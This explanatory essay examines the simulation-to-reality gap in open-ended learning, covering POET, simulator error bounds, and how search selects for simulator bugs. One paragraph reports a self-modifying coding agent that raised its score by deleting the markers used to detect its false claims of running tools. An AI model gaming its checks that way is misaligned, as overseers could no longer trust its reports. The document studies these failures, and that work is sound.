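# The simulation-to-reality gap as a source of unexpected failures in open-ended learning systems

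## The claim and the terms it rests on

An open-ended learning system keeps inventing new tasks and behaviours instead of optimising one fixed goal. The idea comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers try to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution in software. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted it as a possible route to more general abilities. When such a system is meant to control a physical body, such as a legged robot, it does nearly all of its learning in a simulator, a program that stands in for the real environment. Engineers then run what it has learned in the real environment, a step they call transfer. No simulator matches the world exactly, and roboticists call the mismatch the reality gap. Because of this gap, behaviour that looked fine in the simulator can fail after transfer, sometimes in ways nobody had thought to check for.

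Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argued that a good deal of the near-term risk from open-ended systems arises at this step. In a passage headed "Open-Ended Reality Gap" they wrote that many of these risks "likely result from unexpected failures from transfer from simulation into the real world". Their reasoning runs in four steps:

1. Running open-ended search in the real world costs too much to be practical.
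2. Anyone who wants a practical application therefore has to train agents in a simulator and transfer them.
3. The simulator misrepresents the real world somewhere.
4. The agent is not robust to the difference, and it behaves badly on meeting it.

The claim is cautiously worded. It covers "many" near-term risks, is qualified by "likely", and rests on a premise about cost that holds only "currently", so large numbers of cheap robots would weaken it. Ecoffet and colleagues reason from how people would have to build such systems and give no count of accidents. Most of their paper concerns a vaguer and harder problem, whether anyone can steer a creative search process at all. The reality gap comes up near the end, among several topics for which they would like benchmarks. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, put transfer among the suggestions that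 most of his readers would already know.

Cost and the decision to train in simulation depend on budgets, which change. It is very safe to assume that the simulator is wrong somewhere, since Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) state in their survey of the field, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that perfect simulators do not exist. So the claim depends most on the agent's lack of robustness, because an agent that copes with the simulator's errors is not harmed by them.

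### Open-ended search, with POET as the example

Most machine learning is directed search. A researcher writes down an objective, such as accuracy in classifying images, and an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to raise it. Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and varied tasks, behaviours or designs, with no single final objective. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of Tierra, a 1991 system in which self-copying programs share a computer's memory. Parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, evolved from a single hand-written ancestor. The designer of such a system still chooses incentives, but as a guess about which conditions will lead to invention rather than a description of the desired result.

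*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that invents obstacle courses and learns to walk them at the same time. Clune and Lehman both worked on it, and their 2020 paper uses it as a working example. In POET's two-dimensional simulator, a two-legged walker has to cross gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A small neural network controls its hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

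The search begins with one flat course and one untrained walker. Once a walker scores 200 on its own course, POET may copy that course with random changes, perhaps a wider gap or a taller stump. POET pairs each new course with a copy of the parent course's walker and immediately tests that walker on it. It discards the course if the walker scores below 50, which means the course is too hard to learn from for now, or above 300, which means it is too easy. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, measured as the average distance between a course's parameters and those of the five most similar courses, past or present. It then admits the top few and retires the oldest courses when the population grows too large.

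POET continuously trains each pair of course and walker separately. It makes 512 slightly altered versions of a walker's network, scores each one on the course, and shifts the network's weights towards the alterations that did well. The search within each pair is therefore ordinary directed search, and the open-endedness comes from how POET produces the courses.

POET also periodically tests the walkers on one another's courses, both as they are and after one training step there. If a walker does better than the one already on a course, a copy of it takes over. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up, which worked well enough there. POET then derived a course with small stumps from the flat one and put a copy of the walker on it. The copy kept stumbling, and over several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand up and jump. At round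 1,175 POET copied this walker back to the flat course, completing a detour that nobody had planned. It went on to score 349 there, while the shuffling walker reached 309 with the same amount of training.

Such detours seem to matter a lot. About half of the attempts to replace a resident walker succeeded, and when Wang and colleagues switched the exchanges off, POET solved no courses in the hardest class. Training from scratch on a hard course also did badly. On three courses POET had invented and solved, the best scores from five such attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Those walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because a walker loses 100 points if it falls and almost none if it stands still.

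Wang and colleagues use "transfer" to mean the exchange of walkers between courses in the same simulator. This can cause confusion, because in the 2020 claim, and in robotics generally, transfer means running a simulator-trained agent in the real environment, which the POET experiments don't test. "Open-ended" also describes the aim of POET's search more than its results. The obstacles have maximum sizes and the walker has a fixed body, so, as Wang and colleagues concede, the system can eventually run out of harder courses to generate.

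### The reality gap and the performance gap

A walker learns a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In POET, the policy takes in 24 numbers, ten of them from rangefinders that scan the terrain ahead, and outputs four motor commands.

Two things decide how a policy fares in any environment. One is the dynamics: given the present state and an action, what happens next. The other is observation: given the present state, what the sensors report. A simulator approximates both. Aljalbout and colleagues accordingly split the reality gap mainly into a dynamics gap and a perception gap. They write the dynamics gap as

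E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

where T gives the probabilities of the next state after action a in state s, D is some measure of how far two such predictions differ, and E averages over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. The perception gap has the same form, with sensor readings in place of next states. A floor that is more slippery than its simulated version adds to the dynamics gap. A rangefinder that scatters its readings, where the simulated one returns a clean number, adds to the perception gap.

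The term "reality gap" has been in use since at least the 1990s, in evolutionary robotics, where researchers bred robot controllers by artificial selection. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) cites two papers for it, *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) and a 1997 paper by Jakobi alone. The 1995 paper quotes an earlier warning from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 1992 of "a near certainty" that programs which work well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. But evolving controllers on physical robots took too long, so Jakobi and his colleagues at Sussex wanted to know how good a simulation had to be. They evolved controllers in simulation for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, then loaded them onto the real machine.

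One of their failures illustrates the whole problem. In a simulator without noise, evolution produced a robot that scored well by circling its arena forever, turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real Khepera never turns exactly ninety degrees, and its small errors kept it from settling into the circuit. Because its controller ignored the sensors on one side, it ended up hitting things.

To put a number on a failure like that, one has to follow a single policy through both environments. Its expected return J is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

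J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here π is the policy, R is the reward at each moment, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast later rewards lose weight. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the absolute difference between the policy's expected return in the two environments:

performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

A walker that averaged 300 points in the simulator and 120 on a real course would have a performance gap of 180.

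The reality gap is a difference between two environments, the simulator and the real world. The performance gap also depends on the policy, so a large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap. For example, if a simulator models fast, slipping footfalls badly, a sprinting gait will suffer in the real world, while a slow gait that keeps its feet planted may hardly be affected. A policy can also correct for the simulator's errors as it runs. Aljalbout and colleagues likewise say that exact replication of the world is out of reach and that successful transfer does not require it.

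Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that when they ran a four-legged robot's best-scoring simulated gait on the real machine, its score differed by more than 100%. When they had the search favour gaits that it predicted would transfer well, the difference for high-performing gaits fell below 10%, even though they used the same robot and had not corrected the simulator.

Their experiment with a six-legged robot supports the same point under harsher conditions. The simulated robot was intact and the real one was damaged, so the simulator was wrong about the robot's own body in addition to its usual errors. For each kind of damage they tested, an algorithm still searched thousands of gaits evolved for the intact robot and found one that worked well after about a dozen physical trials. The simulator supplied good candidates, but only tests on the damaged robot could show which ones worked.

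The performance gap has obvious flaws as a measure of safety. A walker that falls over immediately in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. So does one that performs equally well in both but kicks a fragile object in reality, if the reward doesn't account for fragile objects. And because the definition uses the absolute difference, a policy that does better in reality than in simulation also has a gap. The gap measures how accurately the simulator predicted the score, not whether the policy causes harm.

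### Why a failed transfer counts as a robustness failure

In discussing harm, Ecoffet and colleagues divide safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, a division they credit to a 2018 post by Ortega and Maini on DeepMind's safety research blog. They explain it using the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner.

Suppose the designer rewards the machine for collecting dirt. It might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt over and over. This is a specification problem because the machine does what the reward encourages, but the reward fails to capture what the designer wanted. Now suppose the reward is fine, but the machine breaks a vase because no vase appeared in its training and it hasn't learned that vases are fragile. This is a robustness problem, bad behaviour that appears when conditions differ from those of training. Assurance covers people's ability to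 understand and control the machine, for example whether anyone can interpret its policy or switch it off easily when something goes wrong.

Transfer failures are the same kind of failure as the vase example, because the reward can stay the same while the environment changes. According to the third step of the argument, the environment always does change, because the simulator models it imperfectly. Ecoffet and colleagues add that the agent "ideally would be robust" to these differences, which implies that the fix should be made in the agent. Improving the simulator is an equally reasonable response, and many roboticists attempt it, but no simulator will match reality completely, so the agent will still have to handle some of the differences.

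The line between robustness and specification problems is less clear than the vacuum cleaner example suggests. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis note that evolution commonly produces simulated robots that "explode": their joints separate in a way the physics should forbid, and the main body shoots off at high speed. If the reward is for distance covered, this is much like the vacuum cleaner puncturing its bag, since both earn a high score in a way nobody wanted. But a vacuum cleaner could also puncture its bag in the real world, where no robot can travel by exploiting a bug in a physics engine. The robot's trick is worthless outside the simulator, so its policy stops working when the environment changes. That makes it defensible to classify the failure as a robustness problem, though the label describes when the failure appears and does not identify its cause.

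Not every failed transfer is a safety failure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories and describes robustness as continuing to operate within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, which is a lower bar than maintaining performance. A robot that stops at a gap it cannot judge has transferred badly but stayed safe, while one that jumps with full confidence because the simulated ground always held has failed on both counts. The 2020 claim is a claim about risk only if it covers failures of the second kind.

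## Why open-ended search runs in simulation

The first step of the argument, that open-ended search costs too much to run in the real world, is a claim about budgets, so published training budgets can test it. Convenient figures come from Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, who compared fourteen curricula, or ways of choosing the training terrain, for simulated four-legged robots. They trained a policy for each of five robot models under each curriculum and did everything five times with different random seeds, which makes 350 runs. The 70 runs on one of the robots lasted 300 million steps each, and the other 280 lasted a billion. At every step the policy reads its sensors and issues one set of motor commands, which covers 0.02 seconds of the robot's time. The total is then

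70 × 300 million + 280 × 1 billion = 301 billion steps

301 billion × 0.02 s ≈ 6 billion s ≈ 190 years

of walking without a pause. Four of the curricula also train a second learner, whose steps this sum leaves out, and with those the figure is about 245 years. In simulation, most runs took between 0.5 and 0.9 hours on a graphics processor, and the four with a second learner took nearly twice as long. One processor could get through the whole comparison in nine to seventeen days.

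The 190 years cover a large comparison, and training a single policy would take much less time. But a single billion-step run still comes to 231 days, and it produces a policy for terrain that varies in only eight respects, such as slope and stair height. An open-ended search should eventually cover a much wider space of tasks.

The simulator is fast because it runs 8,192 robots side by side, 32 on each of 256 terrains, not because it runs each robot much faster than real time. The same number of real robots walking side by side would complete a billion steps in about 41 minutes, which is roughly how long the simulated run takes, including the time for updating the policy. The simulator's main benefit is that the experiment doesn't require thousands of real robots.

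Step counts like these also overstate what learning on a real robot would require, because researchers choose algorithms that suit easily generated data. All 350 runs used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, give PPO as an example of a popular algorithm that needs many trials, a weakness that parallel simulation makes tolerable. Anyone training on a real robot, where each step wears the motors and takes staff time, would choose an algorithm that needs fewer steps.

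POET's budget was larger still. In a full run, it trains up to 20 walkers for up to 25,200 rounds. In each round, 512 altered copies of each walker attempt its course once, for at most 2,000 steps. That allows 258 million attempts and 516 billion steps, or about 330 years if each step represents 0.02 seconds, as it does for the quadrupeds. The real number of training steps is lower, because many attempts end early in a fall and the run starts with a single course. But the total leaves out the trials POET uses to screen new courses and exchange walkers. The successor in *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) ran for 60,000 rounds with 40 courses at a time, which gives a ceiling of about 2.5 trillion steps by the same calculation.

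| Search | Training steps | Robot time at 0.02 s a step | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billion-step quadruped run | 1 billion | 231 days | 0.5–0.9 GPU-hours for most curricula |
| Whole quadruped benchmark | 301 billion | 190 years | about 200–400 GPU-hours |
| POET, one run | up to 516 billion | up to 330 years | about 10 days on 256 processor cores |
| Enhanced POET, one run | up to 2.5 trillion | up to 1,560 years | about 12 days on 750 processor cores |

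DeepMind's XLand agents, which learned to play automatically generated games in a simulated 3D world, had a similar amount of experience. DeepMind reported in 2021 that each agent in the final generation had trained for 200 billion steps, or about 127 years at the same step length.

An open-ended search has no final objective, so it never finishes, and it tends to need more computation as it goes on. The original POET ran short of new obstacles after about 20,000 rounds, but Wang and colleagues found that the enhanced version was still inventing and solving new courses when its run ended at 60,000. Harder courses also take longer to learn. In the original experiments, solving a course took an average of 638 rounds in the easiest of Wang and colleagues' three difficulty classes and 2,178 in the hardest. At 512 attempts a round, 2,178 rounds is about 1.1 million attempts at one course.

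### Breakage, resets and construction

Running trials on a physical robot takes people's time as well as the robot's. *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (Nygaard, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which a University of Oslo group evolved gaits on a real four-legged robot. Each trial took about 30 seconds, of which the robot walked for at most ten. A person carried the robot back to the start each time, and whenever a motor passed 60 °C, everyone waited for it to cool down. The operator could also discard a trial if something unrelated went wrong, such as the operator tripping.

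A simulator resets its scene almost instantly. A billion steps in the quadruped benchmark, at 300 steps an episode, require at least 3.3 million resets. If each reset took 20 seconds on a real robot, resetting would add over two years to the 231 days of walking.

Physical robots can also break. Nygaard and colleagues kept the number of trials low partly because each one adds to the risk of damage, and a damaged robot gives misleading scores from then on. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) excluded combinations of long strides and quick steps that would in theory have moved the robot faster than ten metres a minute, because such gaits might have wrecked it. The risk of breakage therefore limits what a physical search may try as well as how often it may try, which is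 a serious handicap for open-ended search. POET's simulated walkers lose points when they fall, but they are never damaged.

A heavy robot can also injure whoever is close enough to reset it, because an untrained policy sends more or less arbitrary commands to the motors and can make the robot thrash about. The Oslo robot weighed 5.5 kilograms in 2018, so the danger was small. A full-sized humanoid would need barriers and a way to get up without help.

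Directed search can largely avoid building new environments. To train a robot to walk on carpet, a laboratory can buy a carpet. By contrast, POET generates up to 512 candidate courses at a time and keeps only a few. In the quadruped benchmark, the simplest curriculum draws 256 new terrains at random for every six-second episode, or about 100,000 terrains over a billion steps. A laboratory would have to build all of them, even those that proved useless.

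Deciding which courses to keep also uses up trials. Enhanced POET judges a course's novelty by running every current and archived walker on it and checking whether it ranks them differently from other courses. This measure works for any kind of task, but in a comparison on the original obstacles, Wang and colleagues needed 82% more computation with it than with a measure they had designed by hand for those obstacles. Several of the curricula that Gilewicz and colleagues tested use between a fifth and a quarter of their steps to score terrains without training the policy. On hardware, each of these measurements would be another physical trial.

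These problems multiply when agents learn from one another, because each agent needs its own robot. If one robot breaks, its partners have nothing to practise with.

### Searches that did run on physical robots

Despite these costs, some searches have run on real machines. The Oslo experiments, for example, evolved a robot's body together with its gait. The robot, DyRET, has motors that lengthen or shorten its legs. The search selected gaits for both speed and stability and kept a range of compromises between the two.

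In 2018 the group ran the search at two supply voltages, with 192 trials of up to a minute at each. The lower voltage cut the speed and strength of the joints by about 20%. The fastest robots reached about 9 metres a minute at full voltage and just over 6 at the lower one. When the researchers ran the fastest full-voltage design they had selected at the lower voltage, it slowed from 9.0 to 5.6 metres a minute, so evolving robots specifically for the lower voltage seems to have added little top speed. The bodies changed more clearly, with robots using on average 50% of their adjustable leg length at full voltage and 35% at the lower one. Nygaard and colleagues interpret this as a kind of gearing, since shorter legs reduce speed but increase force.

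In the 2020 experiments, the group ran 256 trials per run on two kinds of carpet. The search settled on significantly different bodies and gaits for the two carpets, and the evolved robots did best on new surfaces that resembled the one they evolved on. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (Nygaard, Howard and Glette, 2020), a short overview of both projects, reports a total of six runs of about an hour and ten of just under two hours. Together they took about 26 hours and fewer than 3,000 trials.

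So few trials were enough because the search had few parameters to set. A hand-written gait generator already supplied a four-legged walking rhythm, and evolution adjusted ten parameters in 2018 and eighteen in 2020, including two leg lengths each time. POET's walkers start with no gait and have about 2,800 network weights to set. The Oslo group also has a lower-level controller that leaves more to evolution, but in 2018 it used that controller only in simulation because finding a stable gait with it takes too many trials. People also chose the voltages, the carpets and the two objectives. The experiments show that directed search over a few parameters is practical on hardware, but not that open-ended search is.

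Working on hardware doesn't necessarily avoid transfer problems either. Nygaard and colleagues point out that a robot evolved in a laboratory still faces a mismatch when it operates elsewhere, and that only a system that keeps evolving during operation avoids this mismatch entirely.

SLAC, the method that Hu and colleagues developed, divides the work differently. They wanted a two-armed robot on wheels to learn tasks that involve a lot of contact, for instance sweeping up trash while keeping a bag close by. Building a simulator accurate enough to transfer such a skill directly can take months of tuning, and sponges, marker traces and poured water are hard to simulate well at all. They therefore used a crude simulator and had the robot learn a set of reusable actions in it, with no task to perform. Each action lasts for several time steps and has separate components for separate things the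 robot can affect, such as the direction of its cameras or its contact with a table. Training in the simulator maximises

J = Σᵢ [ I(Sᵢ ; Zᵢ) − λ I(S₋ᵢ ; Zᵢ) ]

where Zᵢ is one component of the action, Sᵢ is the thing it should control, and S₋ᵢ is everything else. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards components that have a recognisable effect on their own target, and the second penalises side effects. Hu and colleagues recommend a small λ, such as 0.1, because the robot sometimes can't move one thing without disturbing another. A further reward steers it away from dangerous behaviour.

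The robot then learned its tasks in the real world by choosing among these actions and receiving rewards. It needed less than an hour of interaction and no human demonstrations. If an action has a slightly different result on the real machine than in the simulator, the task policy can adjust because it learns from the real result.

The difference between an hour and 231 days suggests that much of the enormous amount of training in simulation reflects how easy simulated steps are to run. But the hour came after practice in a simulator, and a person specified each task. Hu and colleagues used simulation for the part of SLAC that most resembles open-ended search, which is discovering varied behaviour without a set task.

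Running many robots at once is another way to collect real-world trials faster. In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google reported that between 6 and 14 robot arms had made more than 800,000 grasp attempts over two months. That is about a quarter of the fresh starts in one billion-step quadruped run. Grasping also suits a fleet unusually well, because an arm bolted in place can't fall over and a dropped object lands back in the bin, where the arm can try again. A search that kept inventing new scenes couldn't rely on objects returning to the bin, and if it used legged robots, they could also fall over.

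### Search over computer code

Most of these problems disappear when the search looks for programs instead of movements. A candidate program runs on an ordinary computer, where people will also use it, and a failed one breaks nothing if the computer is properly isolated. An example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. The system picks an agent, has it rewrite its own code, tests the new version on programming problems, and archives that version if it still works. Zhang and colleagues reported that the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%.

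The candidates run in their real medium, but the search still ranks them by a proxy for usefulness, and a candidate can raise its score without becoming more useful. In one experiment, researchers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming that they had run software tools. One agent improved its score by removing the markers that a program used to detect these claims. This is a specification problem, like the vacuum cleaner's punctured bag, rather than a failed transfer.

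Some searches over code do involve a simulator. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. When the goal is to multiply two matrices with fewer multiplications, the evaluator can check the result directly, so nothing needs to transfer from simulation to reality. When the goal was a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, DeepMind scored candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads. It then deployed the winning rule and reported that it recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, in line with the simulation. A program can therefore have a reality gap if it acts on something outside the computer or has to handle future demand.

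### How much of the "must" survives

In practice, a search that invents its own terrain and trains a legged robot's neural network from scratch still has to run in simulation. A search on POET's scale involves up to hundreds of millions of attempts, and outside simulation somebody would have to build the courses. Cheaper robots would shorten the wait but would not reduce the number of resets or the amount of construction. Algorithms that learn from fewer attempts would reduce all three, and they are probably more likely than cheaper robots to make simulation unnecessary.

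Tuning an existing gait on existing surfaces is easier in simulation but doesn't require it. The Oslo group did it without a simulator, and each run took an afternoon. Learning a prescribed task with ready-made actions is an intermediate case, since SLAC needs a simulator, but only a crude one. The "must" in the 2020 argument is too strong for such tasks, though few people would call them open-ended.

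Search for proofs or algorithms needs no simulator of the physical world when a computer can check the result directly. XLand does use a simulated world, but its agents operate only there, so the simulator is their real environment. They would face a reality gap only if someone tried to use them to control physical robots.

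## How simulator errors become failures on transfer

A search run in simulation inherits the simulator's errors. Many of these errors are deliberate, because a program that simulates thousands of robots at once has to simplify the physics to keep the speed that makes simulation attractive. The harm from a simplification depends on how its effects build up as the robot moves and on which policies the search selects.

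### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues go through the parts of a robot simulator and name a typical symptom for each kind of error. They don't estimate how often the symptoms occur, so the pairs of errors and symptoms below show only what can happen on transfer.

| Part of the simulation | Usual simplification | Symptom on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Bodies touch at points and follow a simple friction rule | Objects slip or wobble in the robot's grip |
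| Flexible parts | Links, joints and objects never bend | The robot behaves unexpectedly with soft objects |
| Mass, inertia and similar values | One fixed number, possibly the wrong one | Movements overshoot or fall short |
| Motors | Instant response, in proportion to the command | Movement is jerky, late or unstable, especially at speed |
| Battery | Constant voltage | The motors produce too little torque |
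| Sensors | Simple random noise of constant strength | The policy fails on noise that varies with the scene and persists over time |
| Communication | No delays or lost messages | The robot freezes, slows down or moves in jerks |
| People | Preset movements and basic reactions | The policy takes advantage of reactions that real people don't have |
| Wear and heat | Left out | Performance drifts, or the robot starts to vibrate |
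| Time | Moves forward in finite steps | Small errors accumulate during long tasks |

Contact is hard to simulate because it changes abruptly. Real materials deform under pressure, friction varies with speed, and a foot can stick, slip and lift off within one stride. Simulators replace this with friction rules that are quick to compute, or with virtual springs between the touching bodies. They also swap detailed shapes for simpler ones and check for collisions only at fixed intervals, so one body can sink into another before the next check.

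Aljalbout and colleagues point out that errors in the motors can dominate a robot's behaviour even when the simulated physics and sensing are perfect. A low-level controller and power electronics turn the policy's command into motor torque, and they may filter the command, delay it or cap the current. Manufacturers often restrict access to this layer, so engineers can't easily reproduce it in the simulator. The battery adds an error that changes during use, because a drop in voltage weakens the motors, as it did in the Oslo group's low-voltage runs.

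Sensor noise is hard to imitate because much of it is structured. Independent random errors average out over repeated readings, but a depth camera tends to lose data along the edges of objects, and more readings from the same position may not recover it.

Simulators rarely include the safety features that engineers often fit to real robots, such as virtual walls or a routine that gradually halts the robot when messages stop arriving. The policy therefore first encounters these features on the real machine and may not respond sensibly.

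An engineer can correct some of these errors by measurement, for instance by weighing a robot's leg. Others are in the simulator's equations, and more accurate measurements won't fix them. In chaotic situations such as turbulent air, even the right equations would not predict the outcome for long, because tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

### How small errors add up

Most of these errors are small in any single time step, but they can accumulate because a robot acts many times a second and each action starts from where the previous one left it. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved what researchers call the simulation lemma, which limits the combined effect of such errors. They were studying agents that build a model of an unknown environment as they explore it, and they needed to know how accurate the model had to be.

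Their environments have N states, which the agent can observe directly. Suppose the model gets every average reward and every transition probability right to within an error of the order of

(ε / (N T G))²

where T is the number of steps that matter and G is the largest return possible in that many steps. Then, with discounted rewards, no policy's expected return in the model differs from its real return by more than ε. Kearns and Singh leave the constants unspecified, and the accuracy they require rises with the number of states. That makes this version awkward for robots, whose joints can take any of countless positions.

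Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state a later form that doesn't depend on N. It assumes that the simulator and the real environment have the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in expected reward in any state. Let ε_T be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, which one finds by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. Then, for every policy and every starting state,

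| V_sim − V_real | ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2 (1 − γ)²)

where V is the expected return from that state. Half of ε_T is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. The other half is the same probability counted again where it is missing.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count. An error in the rewards changes the total reward by at most ε_R at each step, so its total effect grows in proportion to the horizon. An error in the transitions can change every later reward. In a run of H steps without discounting, an error at the first step can affect the remaining H − 1 rewards, an error at the second can affect H − 2, and so on. These add up to H(H − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of H. With discounting, the effective horizon replaces H.

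With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, or two seconds of walking at 0.02 seconds a step. The largest possible return is also 100. Suppose the simulator gets all the rewards right but misplaces 1% of the probability at every step, so that ε_T is 0.02. The bound is then

0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01²) = 99

Although this simulator is right 99% of the time at each step, the lemma still allows a loss of nearly the whole return. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 10, or 9%.

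Lobel and Parr show that the lemma exaggerates when errors are large. Once the real robot has ended up somewhere completely different from the simulated one, further errors can't separate them any more, but the usual proof keeps adding damage at every step. Their replacement is

| V_sim − V_real | ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The two bounds compare as follows for a discount factor of 0.99 and correct rewards. The largest possible return is 100.

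| Probability misplaced at each step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

The newer bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that reaches it exactly. In robot terms, suppose a machine earns one point for every step it stays upright. It never falls in the simulator, but in reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up again. Its expected return is 100 in the simulator and about 50 in reality. The worst case is therefore a mistake the robot can't recover from, and a robot that slips and regains its balance loses much less.

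For small errors the two bounds nearly coincide, so the improved bound still depends on the squared horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr on this point and concludes that improvements have to come from changing the objective used to train the simulator. Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy for the simulator can fall short of the best policy for the real environment by up to twice the bound.

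Comparing probabilities works badly for some physical simulators. If a program predicts that a foot will land on one exact point and it lands a millimetre away, the two outcomes have no probability in common and the bound is useless. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) includes a version for deterministic environments that measures the error as a distance. It requires that

γ L_f (1 + L_π) < 1

where L_f limits how much one step can magnify a small difference in state or action, and L_π limits how strongly the policy's commands react to a difference in state. With a discount factor of 0.99, L_f(1 + L_π) has to stay below about 1.01, so discrepancies may barely grow from one step to the next. A robot climbing stairs can easily break this condition, because a millimetre may decide whether its foot clears the edge.

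All of these results are upper limits, and actual losses may be far smaller, depending largely on where the errors are. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator, instead of the largest error anywhere. The bound is therefore small for a policy that avoids the badly modelled parts of the simulator. But search algorithms choose policies by their simulated scores, so if the errors in a badly modelled part raise the score, the search will tend to favour policies that go there.

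### How search selects for error

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a search draws 1,000 candidate policies at random and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. Write each score as

S = Q + E

where Q is the candidate's true quality and E is the simulator's error in judging it. Let Q and E be independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and the same standard deviation σ. This simulator has no overall bias, since it overrates candidates as often as it underrates them.

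The scores have a standard deviation of √2 σ, or about 1.41σ. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 4.6σ. The search selects on the sum of Q and E, which vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead. The winning policy is about 2.3σ better than average, and its simulator score is too high by another 2.3σ. With a million candidates, the winner's score rises to 6.9σ, of which about 3.4σ is error.

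The share that error supplies depends on how much the errors vary compared with true quality:

share = σ_E² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

If the errors vary only a third as much as quality does, they account for a tenth of the lead. A longer search doesn't change this share, but it increases the absolute overestimate. Searching longer is still worthwhile in this model because true quality also rises, from 2.3σ to 3.4σ.

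Rare but very large errors change that conclusion. Suppose the same model also has a physics bug that one candidate in 100,000 triggers, and that the bug adds 50σ to the score regardless of true quality. In a search over 1,000 candidates, the chance that any of them triggers it is only about 1%. In a search over a million, about ten will trigger it, and the winner will almost certainly be the best-scoring of those ten. Its true quality is on average only about 1.1σ, so the longer search produces a policy that scores far higher but works worse than the one from the shorter search.

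A bug like this is also hard to find by checking the simulator on ordinary behaviour. A test of 1,000 random candidates would miss it 99 times out of 100. Real search algorithms may reach it sooner than random sampling, because they copy and alter high-scoring candidates. A candidate that gains a little from a bug can have descendants that gain much more.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects several such cases in anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake landing aircraft. Some programs applied forces so large that the values overflowed the simulator's number format and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score. Nick Cheney's simulated soft creatures sank into the floor between two time steps, and the simulator pushed them out with a force that gave them free energy. Some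 of Karl Sims's swimming creatures reached impossible speeds by twitching their body parts in a way that let numerical errors accumulate.

These exploits use the same simplifications that make simulators fast, such as finite time steps and occasional collision checks. We can't tell from these anecdotes how common the problem is, because nobody counted the searches that ended without an exploit. The exploits also look absurd, so someone watching the simulation has a good chance of catching them. Smaller errors can be harder to see. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2007) cites a finding by Jakobi and colleagues that controllers can even come to rely on simulated noise if it is unrealistically strong.

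### Flapping wings and robot swarms

Physical experiments provide better evidence on errors of ordinary size. In *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019) evolved flapping wings in a simulator that modelled each wing as a row of flat blades with elastic joints. The search favoured wings that produced a lot of lift for little power and torque. They then built thirteen of the evolved wings and three hand-designed ones, and measured their lift while a motor flapped them five times a second.

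Five of the thirteen evolved wings had a simulated lift above 10 grams. They averaged 12.5 grams in the simulator and 3.2 grams in reality, while the other eight averaged 5.0 grams in the simulator and 6.3 in reality. The wing with the highest simulated lift produced 4.4 grams in reality instead of the predicted 13.9. The wing with the highest real lift produced 10.1 grams, although its simulated lift of 2.9 grams was the lowest of all.

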